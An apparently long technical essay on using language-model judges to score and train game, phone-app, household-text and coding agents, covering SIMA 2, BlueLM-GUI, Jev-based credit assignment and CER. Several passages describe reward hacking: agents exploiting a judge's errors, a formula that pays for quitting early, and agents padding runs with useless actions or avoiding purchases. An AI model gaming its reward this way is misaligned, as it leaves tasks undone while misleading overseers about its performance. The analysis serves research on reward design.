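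One Gemini model can teach another to play even though it plays poorly itself, because judging play doesn't require the same skills. A judge can recognise that a campfire has gone out, for example, without being able to use a mouse and keyboard. Without training on games, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the team's automatically checked tasks, and the more capable Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

### What a score of 50 means

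The reward model uses a rubric covering several aspects of performance, including whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so. Unnecessary actions lower the score. The team has not published the rubric. People compared pairs of recordings and chose the one in which the agent carried out the instruction more successfully. The team then adjusted the wording of the reward model's prompt to align its scores with a small set of these choices.

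Preference pairs test only the order of the scores, not their level. Suppose people prefer a recording in which the agent walks straight to a rain collector to one in which it circles the village first. Scores of 80 and 55 would match that preference, and so would scores of 40 and 15.

The level of the scores matters because the rubric counts any score of 50 or more as a success. The first two scores would make both attempts successes, and the other two would make both failures. A score of 50 also doesn't mean that the agent had a 50% chance of success. One could check the threshold against people's yes-or-no verdicts on single recordings. The SIMA Team collected such verdicts but doesn't report how often the judge agreed with them or with the preference pairs.

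In robotics, the threshold for counting a run as a success can matter a lot. *VLAW* (2026), a method for training robot agents, uses a 4-billion-parameter model to judge each run from 16 frames. When prompted for a plain yes or no, the model accepted too many failures, so the developers instead measured the probability it gave to the word "yes" and counted a run as a success only if that was above 0.8. This substantially reduced the number of false successes on 40 hand-labelled runs. A strict threshold can also reject real successes, but that usually does less harm, because an agent that trains on a false success learns to repeat a failure.

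A rubric can also leave out directness. *RoboReward* (2026) introduces two judges for robot recordings, trained on 45,000 scored attempts. Their prompt, which *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reproduces, has them score each attempt from 1 to 5 based only on the final state. A robot that drops a cup twice before putting it in the right place can still earn a 5, though SIMA 2's rubric would presumably give it a lower score.

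RoboReward also produces examples of failure cheaply, by changing the instructions that accompany videos of successful attempts. A video of a robot putting a cup on a plate, for example, might carry the instruction to put it in a bowl. A judge trained on such examples has to check whether the robot followed the instruction and can't simply reward movements that look competent. In the paper's simple simulations, agents tended to perform better when their rewards were more accurate.

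### Results in ASKA

ASKA is a survival game in which the player builds a Viking village. The SIMA Team kept it out of the agent's original training. In the first experiment, the team replaced the task setter with a fixed list of tasks, including "Gather the berries", "Extinguish the campfire" and "Open the workshop hut menu". At first the agent scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of training it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with at least several hours' experience of the game.

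The reward model that trained the agent also produced these scores, so a higher score could mean that the agent plays better or that it has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. For example, if the reward model couldn't tell the workshop hut from other huts, training would teach the agent to open the menu of whichever hut was nearest, and the agent's score would rise even though it still couldn't do the task.

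The comparison with people has the same weakness. The agent had also practised these tasks under this rubric, and could outscore a player who reached the same result after looking around on the way. The team used programs that check for on-screen text in ASKA to compare SIMA 2 with its predecessor, SIMA 1, but doesn't report results from those programs, or ratings by people, for the self-improved agent.

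The second experiment is a more independent check. This time the team ran the full loop, and the task setter focused on skills that help a player advance, such as gathering resources and crafting. ASKA's crafting menu differs from those in the agent's training games, and the agent struggled with it until the task setter assigned more practice.

People then guided the trained agent through ASKA's technology tree, which sets what a player must obtain or build to unlock the next item. Within an hour the agent had built a shelter, getting much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2. The game's own rules decide whether a player can build a shelter, so an agent that had only learned to exploit the judge would probably have got stuck.

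This is decent evidence that the loop taught the agent something, but weaker evidence about the judge, because the team didn't compare the agent with one that practised just as much but learned from a different reward. People chose the instructions, so the result doesn't show that the agent could plan the route itself. The team also doesn't say how many times it repeated the test.

### Worlds without a game behind them

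The team also ran the loop in Genie 3, a model that generates an interactive three-dimensional world from a text description or an image. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduces its successor. These generated worlds have no inventory or quest log for a program to check, so a judge that works from video is especially useful there.

The agent trained in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. The team then tested it in natural scenes, on tasks such as walking to a red mushroom, and it beat the original agent on most of them. This result makes it unlikely that the agent had merely memorised the training worlds, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the scoring, since the judge may give scores that are too high in both kinds of scene.

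### What one rating costs

The SIMA Team doesn't disclose what grading cost, how large the judge was or how many recordings it rated, so the grading ratio is unknown. Google's current documentation allows a rough estimate of the judge's input per recording. Google says Gemini models sample one frame per second of video by default, and its *Media resolution* page gives about 70 tokens per frame, or 280 at high resolution. At 70 tokens per frame, a one-minute recording comes to about 4,200 tokens and a one-hour recording to about 252,000, not counting audio.

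A judge that rates the recording only at the end reads those 4,200 tokens once. Rereading the recording so far after every second of play, without caching, would take about thirty times as many tokens. The SIMA Team chose Flash-Lite for the agent because the agent has to react quickly, but a judge that rates after play can be a larger and slower model because the game doesn't have to wait for it.

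One frame per second is sparse for some games. A few tasks in the team's other tests had time limits as short as three seconds, which would leave the judge with three frames. The judge would not see a burst of needless clicks between two frames, so directness is hard to judge. For long videos, some Gemini models have a mode that lets the model choose which parts to load and at what frame rate. Google says this is up to 88% more token-efficient, but a judge using it could skip the part of the recording that contains a detour.

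### A phone agent with a published formula

BlueLM-GUI, an agent that operates smartphone apps, also learns from ratings of whole runs, and its developers have published the formula. According to vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), the agent makes eight attempts at each task, with a limit of 20 steps. A language model then receives the goal, everything the agent wrote and did, and the screen at every step. It decides which subgoals the task required and how many of them the agent reached. The reward is

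R = 0.5 × (subgoals reached / subgoals necessary) + 0.5 × (subgoals necessary / steps taken)

The first half of the reward measures progress and the second measures directness. If a task has five necessary subgoals and the agent reaches four of them in 20 steps, the reward is 0.5 × 4/5 + 0.5 × 5/20 = 0.525. The table compares this run with others on the same task.

| Run | Progress half | Directness half | Reward |
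|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches all 5 subgoals in 5 steps | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Reaches 4 subgoals in 8 steps | 0.4 | 0.313 | 0.713 |
| Reaches all 5 subgoals in 20 steps | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Reaches 4 subgoals in 20 steps | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.525 |
| Stops after 1 step, no subgoal reached | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A quick run that misses a subgoal can score higher than a slow one that finishes the task. If the missing subgoal is the tap that confirms an order, the user gets nothing from the quick run. For this reason, vivo gives no credit for partly finished tasks in its own benchmark.

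The last row shows a more serious problem. The directness half counts all the necessary subgoals, whether or not the agent reached them, so a run that stops early gets a high score for being short. The printed formula has no upper limit, and the report gives no separate rule for such runs. Even if the ratio of subgoals to steps were capped at 1, an agent that quits at once would get 0.5, more than the 0.425 for reaching three subgoals in 20 steps. If both halves of the score counted only the subgoals the agent reached, quitting at once would score 0, which would fix the problem.

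In practice, BlueLM-GUI doesn't seem to have learned to quit. Training on live phones raised its success rate on vivo's basic benchmark from 74.9% to 82.0%. The training software may contain a rule that the printed formula omits, or other parts of the training may have outweighed the fault.

The system takes a majority vote over several verdicts from the judge on each run, which adds to the cost of grading. The report doesn't name the judge model or give that cost, but it does compare two versions of the judging. In the older version, the judge read each run once and could accept it if any one of several conditions held. In the newer version, it checked a list of conditions against particular screenshots, required all of them to hold, and did this five times. The trained agent's success rate on the harder of vivo's two benchmarks was 72.5% with the older version and 77.4% with the newer.

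The vivo team attributes the gain to a more reliable reward. This is plausible, but the team changed the conditions and the number of verdicts together, so the test can't show whether the four extra verdicts were worth their cost. The benchmark is a more independent measure than SIMA 2's scores on the fixed tasks. Several models judge each run under different sets of rules, and a run counts as a success only if they all agree. People decide the cases where the models disagree.

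### What a final rating cannot tell the agent

A rating of 30 for "Extinguish the campfire" doesn't show what went wrong. The agent may never have found the fire, or it may have reached the fire and pressed the wrong key. In the second case, training on the rating alone discourages the walk to the fire as much as the wrong key. The rating also comes only after the attempt ends, so it can't be used to stop a hopeless attempt early.

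BlueLM-GUI's judge therefore also rates every action, with the whole run as context. A necessary action gets +1, a harmless but useless one gets 0, and one that takes the task off course gets −1. The software standardises these ratings within the run, as GRPO does with rewards within a group, and adds them to the run's advantage over the other seven attempts.

Suppose a run has an advantage of −0.5 and its four actions are rated +1, +1, +1 and −1. The mean rating is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 1, so the standardised ratings are 0.5 for each good action and −1.5 for the bad one. Adding the run's advantage gives 0 for each good action and −2 for the bad one. If the judge identified the bad action correctly, only the action that caused the problem is penalised.

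SIMA 2 limits the problem differently, by keeping tasks small. Each rating covers one instruction, so fewer actions share the credit or blame. The technology-tree test involved a much longer run, an hour of play, but people broke it up into instructions, and the team reports no single rating for the whole hour. The results therefore support rating short tasks, but they don't show that an agent could learn much from a single rating of a run of thousands of steps. The SIMA Team lists very long tasks among the agent's remaining difficulties.

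Splitting a game into small tasks also means that nothing rates the agent's progress through the whole game. An agent that gathers sticks ten times can earn ten high scores, even if the village needs no more sticks. Overall progress depends on the task setter choosing useful instructions, because SIMA 2's reward model rates only how well the agent carries them out.

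## A household text game: what to ask the judge and what to show it

BlueLM-GUI's judge is given the whole run when it rates each action. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much having the whole run helps, and how much depends on the question the judge answers about each action. It uses two text environments. ALFWorld is a game of household tasks, such as "put a clean sponge on the cart", in which the agent issues commands like "go to", "take" and "clean" and the game replies in text. WebShop imitates an online shop, where the agent has to find a product that fits a description, choose options such as size and colour, and buy it.

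### Decision models

Most of the experiments use Jev, which the company TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, as the judge. Jev is a decision model, which takes a question and some context and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list or a number between 0 and 1. It writes no text. A developer can send one record with many questions about it, and Jev answers each separately, according to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*. OpenAI offers another decision model, built with GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) reports that it is up to ten times as fast as Luna through the usual interface. Perplexity made a third, Decider v1.2, by fine-tuning the language model Qwen3.8-27B.

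Decision models are cheap to run and only just count as generative judges. They take instructions in ordinary language, as other generative judges do, but output a number without an explanation, as a scalar reward model does.

An ordinary language model can do the same job if the developer reads its probabilities instead of its text. The prompt asks for a single word, Yes or No, and the score is

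score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives Yes a probability of 0.6 and No 0.2, the score is 0.75. Liu and colleagues compared three decision models with Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Luna. They calculated Qwen's scores this way and also asked it to write a score, while GPT-6 Luna wrote its scores.

### Two views of a run and two questions

The judge scores one action at a time. In the prefix condition, it gets the goal and the run up to and including that action, but not the game's reply. In the hindsight condition, it gets the whole run. Liu and colleagues removed any label that reported success or failure, and left out the agent's written reasoning in both conditions.

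The success question is how likely the agent is to complete the task within its remaining steps if it takes this action and then carries on as usual. In reinforcement learning terms, this is the value of the position after the action. The contribution question is "Did the target action make a useful contribution toward completing the goal?", with the added instruction that a later failure doesn't cancel earlier progress and a later success doesn't make a detour useful.

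### A cold mug in the cabinet

In one recorded run, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It took a mug from the coffee machine at step 4 and put it, still cold, in the cabinet at step 6. It then took the mug out, heated it in the microwave at step 10 and returned it to the cabinet at step 12. The table gives Jev's answers to the contribution question for seven of the twelve steps, as Jev is shown more of the run.

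| Step | Run up to the action | With the game's reply | With 25% of the rest | With 50% | With 75% | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Look around again | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 6. Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 7. Take the mug back | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 8. Walk to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
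| 9. Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 10. Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 12. Put the hot mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

When shown only the prefix, Jev gave 0.79 to putting the cold mug away and 0.20 to opening the microwave, roughly the reverse of what the task needs. The game's replies made this worse because they showed that the mug was in the cabinet and that the microwave was merely open. The score for opening the microwave rose to 0.66 when Jev was also shown the next step, heating the mug, and to 0.76 when it was shown the whole run. The score for walking to the microwave followed the same pattern. It stayed at 0.19 when Jev was shown the first quarter of the remaining steps, which covered only opening the door, and rose to 0.40 when it was shown the first half, which included the heating.

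Repeating "look" scored about the same throughout, because the previous step had already produced the same description of the room and no later event could change that.

Hindsight corrected the worst of these scores, but not all. Putting the cold mug away still scored 0.60, higher than the walk to the microwave, even though its only effect was to make the agent take an extra action to undo it.

In 116 recorded situations, the agent was standing at the destination with an object that it still had to clean, heat or cool. Liu and colleagues let each model continue from there, then asked it to judge the first action of every continuation that succeeded. Jev's average score rose from 0.41 when it saw only the prefix to 0.59 when it also saw the rest of the run. That rise doesn't prove better judgment, because a judge that sees a successful ending may score every action higher.

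### Why the success question fails in hindsight

If the judge is shown that the mug ended up hot and in the cabinet, it can give the same answer for every step when asked whether the task will succeed, because success followed both the opening of the microwave and the pointless second look. The question is meant to be about the agent's chances when it plays as it usually does. A single run doesn't settle that, but the judge can easily answer from the ending instead.

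To measure this, Liu and colleagues took 462 ALFWorld runs and used the game's internal state to label two kinds of action. A milestone action achieves a subgoal, such as heating the mug. A no-op changes nothing and reveals nothing new. These are Jev's average scores with the whole run in view:

| Kind of action | Success question | Contribution question |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | 0.632 | 0.659 |
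| Other | 0.604 | 0.440 |
| No-op | 0.577 | 0.298 |

Within the same run, milestones scored 0.36 higher than no-ops on the contribution question but only 0.05 higher on the success question. The other five models also separated milestones from no-ops better on the contribution question.

The contribution scores still contain many errors. In a run with four milestones, for example, a perfect judge would give those four actions the top four scores. By this test, Decider v1.2 missed 36.5% of milestones. Qwen3.8-27B, the model it came from, missed 49.6% when it wrote out its scores and 41.8% when the software read its Yes and No probabilities. So more than half of Decider's advantage over Qwen's written scores may come from not writing scores out, and the rest from its extra training. Decider also cost 43% less per score than Qwen did when writing them out.

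### Adding the scores to the reward

During training, the agent makes eight attempts at each task, and Jev scores every action after the attempts end. The software adds these scores to the ordinary GRPO advantage:

advantage of an action = GRPO advantage of its run + λ × (score of the action − mean score in the group)

The mean covers all the actions in the eight runs, and λ is 0.5. Suppose the mug run has a GRPO advantage of 0.5 and the mean score is also 0.5. Opening the microwave then gets 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.76 − 0.5) = 0.63, and the second look gets 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.23 − 0.5) = 0.365. Putting the cold mug away gets 0.55, so training would slightly encourage the mistake.

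The adjustments are small compared with the outcome reward, but they still distinguish useful actions from useless ones when all eight runs fail and the agent would learn nothing from GRPO alone.

With the success question, the formula uses the judge's estimate rather than the change in that estimate from one step to the next, so a wasted action in a promising run can earn more than a good action in a poor one. The experiment therefore doesn't test progress as a change in value.

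### Results for the four combinations

The agent was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows how many test tasks it completed after training. Some ALFWorld tasks have steps in a fixed order, because the agent must clean, heat or cool an object before putting it away.

| Scores used in training | ALFWorld, fixed order | ALFWorld, other tasks | ALFWorld, all | WebShop |
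|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO alone) | about 74% | about 69% | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Prefix, success question | 75.0% | 82.9% | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Prefix, contribution question | 79.9% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Hindsight, success question | 70.6% | 68.1% | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Hindsight, contribution question | 86.8% | 79.2% | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Asking the judge about contribution in hindsight gave the best overall result in both environments. In ALFWorld, it beat asking about success from a prefix only on the tasks with a fixed order, and did almost four points worse on the others. This pattern fits the mug example, because seeing the rest of the run helps most when an action's purpose becomes clear only later.

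Agents trained with the contribution question in hindsight also finished sooner, completing 50.7% of WebShop tasks within five actions, compared with 27.7% for the success question in hindsight. The small agent beat a 7-billion-parameter one trained with GRPO alone, which reached 77.6% in ALFWorld and 66.1% in WebShop. With Jev's scores, the larger agent reached 83.8% in ALFWorld and 73.6% in WebShop.

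Some of the differences between rows could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues tested each trained agent three times, but that doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. In a separate ALFWorld experiment with three training runs per method, described below, the standard deviation between runs was typically three to four points, so the 3.9-point gap between 82.9% and 79.0% is weak evidence for hindsight. The 13.6-point gap between the two questions when asked in hindsight is much harder to attribute to chance.

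The GRPO figures come from an earlier paper by another team, whose released software allows 50 actions per ALFWorld task. The agents trained with Jev had only 30, so the action limit is unlikely to explain their lead.

### A poor player as a judge

When Jev chose the actions itself, it completed only 42.9% of the same ALFWorld tasks. It completed 70.8% of tasks that involve putting away two objects in either order, but only 14.7% of tasks with a fixed order. Typically, it put a mug down on the table without heating it first.

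Jev seems able to choose the heating step when the goal asks for nothing else. In the 116 situations described above, it gave 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down and 14.6% to actions that would clean, heat or cool it. When Liu and colleagues shortened the goal, for example from "put a heated mug on the side table" to "heat a mug", the share for the required actions rose to 77.6%. A reminder to consider dependencies between the requirements barely helped any of the models. Adding a worked example about a mug raised Jev's success rate from these situations only from 19.0% to 24.1%.

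A player has to foresee that putting the mug down will leave the task unfinished, while a judge with the whole run can see what happened. That probably explains much of the difference between how well Jev plays and how well it teaches. But the agent also learned from the real outcome of every run, which could correct some of Jev's mistakes. Liu and colleagues didn't train an agent on Jev's scores alone, so it isn't clear how much an agent could learn from a weak player's judgment without that correction.

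### The same judge in a second experiment

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, also used Jev to train the 1.5-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld and WebShop. They ran GRPO themselves, with the same training games for both methods in ALFWorld, so their results are stronger evidence that the scores help than the comparison with published figures. Jev's scores raised success in ALFWorld from 66.3% to 90.0% in rooms like those used in training and from 63.7% to 92.9% in new rooms. On WebShop, it rose from 59.1% to 72.2%.

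Here too, Jev was given the record of the whole run, with a last line reporting whether the agent had succeeded. Fan and colleagues asked Jev whether the step made progress, considering everything earlier in the record, and listed what should count, such as going to a place the agent hadn't searched. They also tried a version that told Jev to consider what happened afterwards. Partway through training, results with this version were similar in familiar rooms (72.9% against 72.1%) and worse in new ones (77.1% against 82.9%), with one training run for each version. Both versions included the complete record, so the comparison doesn't test whether showing the judge later events works better than showing it only the run so far. It does suggest that telling the judge to consider later events adds little when it can already see them.

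The scores were most useful early in training. In the first round on ALFWorld, all eight attempts failed in 9 of the 16 groups. Steps that reached a new place, or opened or handled an object, made up 21% of all steps in those groups but 93% of the tenth that ranked highest on Jev's scores.

A hand-written rule did much worse. It gave 1 to any valid action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier step, and 0 to everything else. Agents soon learned to look around and check what they were carrying, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 rounds, the agent trained with this rule completed 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone and 72.1% with Jev.

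Jev's scores also caused a problem on WebShop. The untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average and searches 0.46. When Fan and colleagues compared every step with the overall mean of 0.20, the agent learned to keep browsing. In a pilot run, the number of purchases in 128 attempts fell from 39 to 23 within three rounds, although an agent can't complete the task without buying something. The team then compared purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches, so the agent still lost credit for a bad purchase but not simply for buying.

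Liu and colleagues used an overall mean on WebShop and still got good results, possibly because their adjustments were smaller. With their formula, a score of 0.08 against a mean of 0.20 changes the advantage by −0.06. Fan and colleagues divided the difference from the mean by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation were 0.25, the same score would change the advantage by −0.48 at full weight.

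### What the grading cost

Liu and colleagues trained each agent for 150 rounds of 16 tasks with eight attempts each, or 19,200 runs. With the contribution question in hindsight, Jev's bill for the small ALFWorld agent was $30.07. The provider charges $0.042 per million tokens that Jev reads and nothing for its answers, so

$30.07 / $0.042 ≈ 716 million tokens

or about 37,300 per run. The agent could read up to 2,048 tokens and write up to 512 for each action. Over 30 actions, that makes at most 76,800 tokens per run, or 1.47 billion in all. The judge therefore processed at least 49% as many tokens as the agent, and more to the extent that the agent's prompts and replies fell short of the limits or its runs ended early. For WebShop, the bill was $22.21, which corresponds to 529 million tokens, or at least 40% of the agent's total.

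TypeSafe AI hasn't disclosed Jev's size, so these shares can't be converted into grading ratios in compute. *AbductionBench* (2026), a test of reasoning from clues, notes that the public documentation specifies neither the architecture nor the training data. The ALFWorld ratio would be at least 0.49 if Jev used 1.5 billion parameters per token, like the agent, and at least 8.7 if it used 27 billion. Jev's low price doesn't establish how much compute it uses either. Almeida (2026), the company's founder, writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that the company can't prove the price isn't subsidised.

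Liu and colleagues sent a separate request for each action and included the whole run each time, so Jev read a 30-action run 30 times. A prefix judge would have read the equivalent of 15.5 runs. In the earlier 1,000-turn example, one hindsight request per turn would use 1.2 billion tokens, or about $50 per run even at Jev's price, if Jev could accept a record that long. Reading the record once and asking all the questions together would cost about five cents, plus the cost of the questions. Hindsight suits this approach because every question refers to the same finished record.

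Fan and colleagues put up to 24 questions in each request and paid $0.039 per 1,000 scored steps, compared with at least $0.052 for Liu and colleagues. The saving was modest partly because their runs lasted up to 50 steps and they repeated a much longer question for each step. Scoring took under 2% of the training time. Agents trained with Jev also finished their tasks sooner, so training took less time than with GRPO alone. On one set of games, training time fell from 69.9 hours to 59.9.

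A language model that reasons before answering costs far more. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) compared models on choosing an agent's next action. Jev cost $0.13 per 1,000 decisions and had an accuracy of 0.763, while a reasoning model cost $9.84 and had an accuracy of 0.884. At 73 times the price, a $30 grading bill would become about $2,200. Neither ALFWorld experiment trained an agent with a reasoning judge, so it is unknown whether the extra accuracy would be worth the added cost in training.

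### Longer runs and unfinished ones

The runs in these experiments were short (at most 30 actions for Liu and colleagues and 50 for Fan and colleagues), and both teams used only the two text environments. A Pokémon errand can take hundreds of steps, and a judge would have to connect events much further apart than opening a microwave and heating a mug. Jev may be poorly suited to that. In *AbductionBench*, Jev scored 88.0% on a set of short everyday explanations, near the top of the models tested. On long detective stories, where the answer depends on many clues, it scored 36.0%, compared with 73.3% for the best language model.

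Version 1.14 of TypeSafe AI's *Jev* may make its input less of a restriction. According to the announcement, it adds experimental support for images and longer records, although the company doesn't yet vouch for these features in production.

Hindsight is also unavailable during a run, so a judge that decides whether to stop an agent has only the prefix. With only the prefix, the two questions did about equally well in ALFWorld, at 79.0% and 78.3%. Such a judge could wait a few steps before scoring an action. In 167 recorded runs, Liu and colleagues ranked each run's actions by Jev's scores and measured how far the ranking moved as they revealed more of the run. Adding only the game's reply moved each action by an average of 1.95 places, and adding the whole run moved it by 3.30. These figures measure how much the judgments changed, not whether they improved. In the microwave example, the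 reply alone didn't help, but one more step did. For the 600-step trip to fetch a drink for the guard in Pokémon Red, a judge might have to wait hundreds of steps before the purpose of turning back became clear.

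## Coding agents: predicting success before the run ends

The judges in the household game and the online shop scored finished runs, so grading only added to the agent's cost. A judge that scores unfinished runs can also reduce that cost. Suppose a coding agent takes 100 steps per attempt and a developer wants the best of eight attempts. Finishing all eight takes 800 steps. If a judge picks one after each has run for 20 steps, the agent takes 160 steps before the choice and 80 after it, or 240 in all. If the judge chooses as well from unfinished runs as from finished ones, the developer saves money as long as grading costs less than the 560 steps avoided.

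Coding suits this kind of experiment because a program can check the final result. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. An agent reads an issue, explores and edits the project's code, and submits a change. Hidden tests then check whether the change resolves the issue.

### Comparing unfinished runs

Contextual Early Reward (CER), which Yao and colleagues introduced in September 2026, chooses among unfinished runs of the same task. The judge is a language model that reads the issue, a summary of earlier work and the latest steps of every run. It writes between one and six criteria that separate the runs, each with a weight and a scale from 1 to 5. It then scores one run on one criterion at a time, and has to cite evidence from the run before giving a number. The score of an unfinished run h is the weighted average

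s(h) = Σ wₖ rₖ(h) / Σ wₖ

where rₖ(h) is the run's score on criterion k, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion.

Suppose the criteria are finding the cause of a bug (weight 2), reproducing the failure (weight 1) and checking that nothing else broke (weight 1). Run A scores 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and run B scores 0.5, 1 and 0.75. Run A has the higher weighted average, 0.75 to 0.69, but with equal weights run B would win by 0.75 to 0.67. Real criteria are usually more specific. For an issue about file permissions in the web framework Django, one criterion was whether the agent applied the new default only to the final uploaded files and kept temporary files secure.

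Because CER only picks the best run, its scores have to rank the runs correctly but don't have to be probabilities. All the runs must have reached the same step, because CER gives longer runs higher scores.

The judge does better when it can compare the runs directly. In a test on 100 tasks, when it wrote and applied separate criteria for each run without seeing the others, the share of tasks solved fell by 4.0 percentage points with one agent and 3.0 with another.

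### Lessons from earlier mistakes

CER also gives the judge advice drawn from past tasks. The team looked for groups of earlier runs in which the judge had ordered fewer than half of the pairs correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the test results, wrote a short lesson for each group. Each lesson describes when it applies, which evidence to trust or distrust, and when the runs are too similar to tell apart. The judge then rescored the group using the lesson, and the team kept the lesson only if the judge ordered more pairs correctly.

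For a new task, a keyword search retrieves the six most relevant lessons. The search excludes lessons from the task itself, but 51–60% of the retrieved lessons came from other issues in the same project, so it is unclear how much they would help with an unfamiliar codebase. Removing the lessons lowered success on the 100 tasks by 1.3 points with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and 2.3 points with Qwen 3.6 27B, each serving as both agent and judge. Lessons from Qwen, the stronger of the two at these tasks, raised Nemotron's results by one to two points, while Nemotron's lessons lowered Qwen's by five to seven.

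### Searching with the scores

The system uses these scores to decide which runs the agent should continue. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent extends the leading unfinished runs by 20 steps, producing eight continuations in total.
2. The judge writes criteria and scores the continuations.
3. If some continuations tie, the judge writes new criteria for those alone and scores them again.
4. The software drops any continuation that scores below its parent, the run it grew from, and keeps the best of the rest for the next round.

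In step 4, the judge compares each continuation directly with its parent. A score of 0.5 means no progress, so the software drops any continuation that scores lower. If it drops all eight, it keeps the previous choice and returns to runs it had set aside. After the last round, the agent finishes only the chosen run.

Extending several runs instead of just the best one raised success by about 2.3 points for both agents on the 100 tasks. Tie-breaking added less than a point. Dropping runs that fell below their parents raised Nemotron's success by 1.5 points but lowered Qwen's by 1.3. Most of Qwen's runs end within two or three rounds, so the search has little time to recover if it drops a good run. With so few tasks, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

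### Results on SWE-bench Verified

For each method, the table shows the share of tasks solved by the run it chose and the average number of tokens per task, including those used for judging. The strongest rival method writes criteria for eight finished runs but uses no lessons from past tasks.

| Method | Nemotron: solved | Nemotron: tokens | Qwen: solved | Qwen: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no judge | 58.6% | 3.15 million | 64.5% | 0.64 million |
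| Best rival, eight finished runs | 63.4% | 25.95 million | 69.4% | 5.38 million |
| CER, 20 steps | 64.8% | 3.96 million | 68.6% | 1.89 million |
| CER, 40 steps | 65.2% | 6.28 million | 70.2% | 3.99 million |
| CER, 60 steps | 67.6% | 9.14 million | 71.4% | 5.01 million |
| Perfect choice among eight finished runs | 76.2% | 25.19 million | 78.6% | 5.11 million |

With Nemotron, CER at 20 steps beat the best competing method while using 15.3% as many tokens. With Qwen, it needed 40 steps and 74.2% as many tokens to do the same. The saving is smaller with Qwen because its runs are shorter, so choosing a run early avoids fewer tokens. After 60 steps, all the runs were still unfinished on 188 of the 500 tasks with Nemotron, but on only 17 with Qwen.

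The results at 20 steps are the best evidence about the judging itself, because the search has completed only one round and hasn't yet extended the runs rated highest. Choosing from the beginnings of runs scored 1.4 points (seven tasks) higher than the rival's choice from finished runs with Nemotron, and 0.8 points (four tasks) lower with Qwen. The larger gains at 60 steps also reflect the search producing better runs to choose from. Yao and colleagues didn't repeat the whole experiment because they considered it too expensive, so the variation between repetitions is unknown.

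### What the judge adds to the bill

The table also gives the cost of grading finished runs. The rival method scores the same eight Nemotron runs that a perfect choice would pick from. The runs alone take 25.19 million tokens, and the runs plus grading take 25.95 million:

(25.95 − 25.19) / 25.19 ≈ 3%

The same calculation gives about 5% for Qwen, whose runs are shorter.

These percentages are grading ratios only if every token costs the same. The agent and judge are the same model, which makes that more plausible. But an average Nemotron run uses 3.15 million tokens, far more than the model could read at once, so the count must include the history that the software resends at every step. With prefix caching, the agent would process that history only once. If each run had 60 equal steps, resending would multiply the count by about 30, so eight average runs would contain only about 0.83 million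 tokens of new text. If the judge's 0.76 million tokens had little repetition, the grading ratio would be about 0.9 instead of 0.03. The judge's prompts repeat text too, so the real ratio is probably between the two.

The 3% also covers only one round of judging on finished runs. CER judges more often, so judging can make up a larger share. With Qwen, a scalar reward model that also chose among eight 20-step beginnings used 1.57 million tokens, compared with CER's 1.89 million. The written judgments probably account for most of the difference, which is about a sixth of CER's total. With Nemotron, the difference was only 0.05 million tokens, although the length of the chosen runs also affects these totals.

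The search also adds waiting time, because the agent can't continue until each round of judging is over. Three rounds of search need three pauses, compared with one for choosing among finished runs. The team expects these pauses to be short compared with a run but doesn't report how long they last.

### Training on the first 40 steps

In a separate experiment, the team trained a smaller agent, Qwen 3.5 9B, on unfinished runs. The agent made eight attempts at each task, each stopped at 40 steps. GPT-5.6 Luna scored the attempts against criteria the team had prepared beforehand, so training itself needed no finished runs or tests. Each run's advantage was its score minus the group's average. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the criteria by comparing earlier runs of the same tasks with their test results, and a program then adjusted the criteria's weights until the scores matched those results as closely as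 possible.

The trained agent solved 51.6% of test tasks, up from 44.5% before training. An agent trained on full runs, with the test results as its reward, reached 49.7%. As a control, the team trained an agent that finished every run and was rewarded on the test results but learned only from the first 40 steps of each run. It reached 49.8%, so ignoring the later steps doesn't explain the first agent's higher score.

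CER used 52.7% fewer tokens during training, including the judge's. Its runs averaged 37.3 turns, compared with 60.2 for full runs. It also discarded fewer groups, 9.9% compared with 34.3%, because the judge often found differences between runs that the tests scored equally. If discarded groups were as long as the others, the two effects together would reduce the turns per usable group by

1 − (37.3 / 60.2) × (0.657 / 0.901) ≈ 55%

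which is close to the reported saving.

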